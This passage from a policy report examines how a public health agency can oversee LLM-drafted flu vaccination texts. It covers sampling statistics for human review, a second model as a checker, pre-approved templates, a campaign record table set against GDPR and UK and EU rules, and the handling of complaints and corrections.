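If 0.1% of texts are faulty, a sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no faults. At 95% confidence, a clean sample of that size therefore rules out only fault rates above 0.1%, or 2,000 in 2 million texts. When a sample is clean, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of texts read.

| Texts read, with no fault found | Reading time | Faulty texts that could remain |
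|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5 hours | About 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 25 hours | About 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 250 hours | About 200 |

Whether 2,000 faulty texts would matter depends on the fault. An awkward sentence is harmless, but wrongly telling 2,000 people that the vaccine is safe for people with their allergy would be a serious failure.

The calculation also assumes that readers notice every fault. Government Communications doubts that "a human in the loop" is enough, because reviewers get tired, work under time pressure and may lack the right training. If readers miss one fault in five, the limit after 3,000 clean texts rises from 2,000 to 2,500.

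Random samples are especially likely to miss faults in texts sent to small groups. Suppose 20,000 of the adults get their texts in Somali. A sample of 3,000 would include only about 30 of those texts. If all 30 were fine, nearly 10% of the Somali texts, or about 1,900, could still be faulty. The agency should sample each language separately. If it read 300 Somali texts and found no faults, the number that could still be faulty would fall to about 200.

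Another LLM could check every text and pass suspicious ones to staff. Suppose 2,000 texts are faulty, and the second model catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the good ones. Staff would read about 21,900 texts, which would take 182 hours, and 100 faulty ones would still go out. This is much better than sampling alone, but the error rates are assumptions until the agency tests the model on texts with known faults. The unflagged texts would also not qualify for the human review exception to the EU's labeling rule.

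Approving templates avoids most of this work. An official approves six wordings, and ordinary software fills in the clinic and the date. Six wordings in six languages for 40 clinics make 1,440 versions, not counting the dates. Reviewers who know the languages can read every version in 12 hours.

A fault in a template reaches more people than a fault in a text written for one person. If each template goes to a sixth of the 2 million adults, one mistake reaches about 333,000 of them. But reviewers can spend an hour on each template, ask a doctor to read it and try it on a few patients. They couldn't do this for 2 million separate texts.

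Even with templates, the clinic database may contain a wrong address, or the software may send the Polish text to people who read Ukrainian. Staff should check a random sample of recipients for these errors. Templates also rule out wording written for each person, but there is little evidence so far that such wording would make a short text more effective.

### A record for one campaign

Auditors, review boards and dissatisfied recipients need a record of the campaign, regardless of which tool the agency used. The last column of the table lists the closest existing rule.

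| Item | What the flu agency would enter | Do existing rules require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and authority | More flu shots this winter; the legal power; the official who approved the campaign | Partly; the GDPR requires a purpose and a legal basis for using personal data |
| Model and prompts | Model, version, dates of use, instructions and fact sheet | Partly; the UK standard covers the model if the tool is in scope, but not each campaign's prompts |
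| Variants | Every wording sent, with its dates and who approved it | No general duty to publish; in the EU, the agency needs evidence of human review to leave off an AI label |
| Recipients | How many people got each text, by age group and language, and how the agency chose them | Partly; the GDPR requires records of the categories of people and data |
| Results | Effect of each text on vaccinations, including texts that did nothing | Recommended in guidance |
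| Complaints | Number and type for each text, and what the agency did | Partly, for complaints about personal data |
| Power to stop | The person on duty who can halt the texts, and a deputy | No |

The EU AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, and a tool that drafts flu reminders is unlikely to be one.

The record should include prompts because they can explain a fault. If a text contains a false deadline, it matters whether the model invented it or an official typed "make it sound more urgent". The record should also include the model's version and dates, because suppliers keep replacing their models. The Cabinet Office updated Assist's record in October 2025 to show a new model. Anyone investigating an older message needs to know which model was in use when it was drafted.

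The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) advises evaluators to consider a randomized trial first, describe exactly what the comparison group received, and consult an ethics committee. An agency that followed this advice would have most of what the record needs on results. But the guidance is not binding, and officials have a motive to omit disappointing results. The agency can reduce that temptation by publishing the entry before the campaign, with the results blank and a date by which it will fill them in.

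The last item is the easiest to overlook. If the only person who can apply the stopping rules is away for the weekend, an intervention that should be stopped on Saturday will keep running until Monday.

The public version can fit on two pages plus the texts. It should contain only totals, so that nobody can look up a neighbor's vaccination status. The agency also needs a private file of who got which text and when, for audits and for correcting mistakes.

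### Complaints and corrections

Suppose the agency texts 12,000 people the wrong closing time for a clinic, and nine of them call to complain that they found the doors locked. The agency should use its file to send a correction to all 12,000, rather than only apologizing to the nine as an ordinary complaints office would. Others may have made the same trip, and some may not have gone yet.

The agency can offer the nine people a reserved appointment and pay their bus fares. The correction should invite others who made the trip to ask for the same. The agency cannot identify people who gave up on the shot without telling anyone, so it might also keep the clinic open late for an extra week.

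Complaints will reveal only some of the errors. People are poor at noticing false claims, as the experiments with AI persuaders showed, and someone who believes a false text has no reason to complain. The agency could phone 300 randomly chosen recipients and ask what they thought the message meant. If 15 of them thought they would have to pay for the shot, about 100,000 of the 2 million adults might have the same misunderstanding, even if none of them had complained.

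Some complaints will be about targeting. For example, a woman with no heart condition may ask why she got a text about heart disease. The agency should tell her what data it used, correct the wrong diagnosis in her record so that next year's campaign doesn't use it, and check whether the same error affected other people.

Someone outside the campaign team should handle complaints the team has rejected, because the team has an interest in defending its own text. If the flu agency filled in a form like the one for Assist, its entry under "Appeals and review" could read: "Reply HELP or call us. We will answer within five working days. If you disagree, ask for a review by someone who did not work on the campaign. You can also complain to the ombudsman or the data protection regulator."
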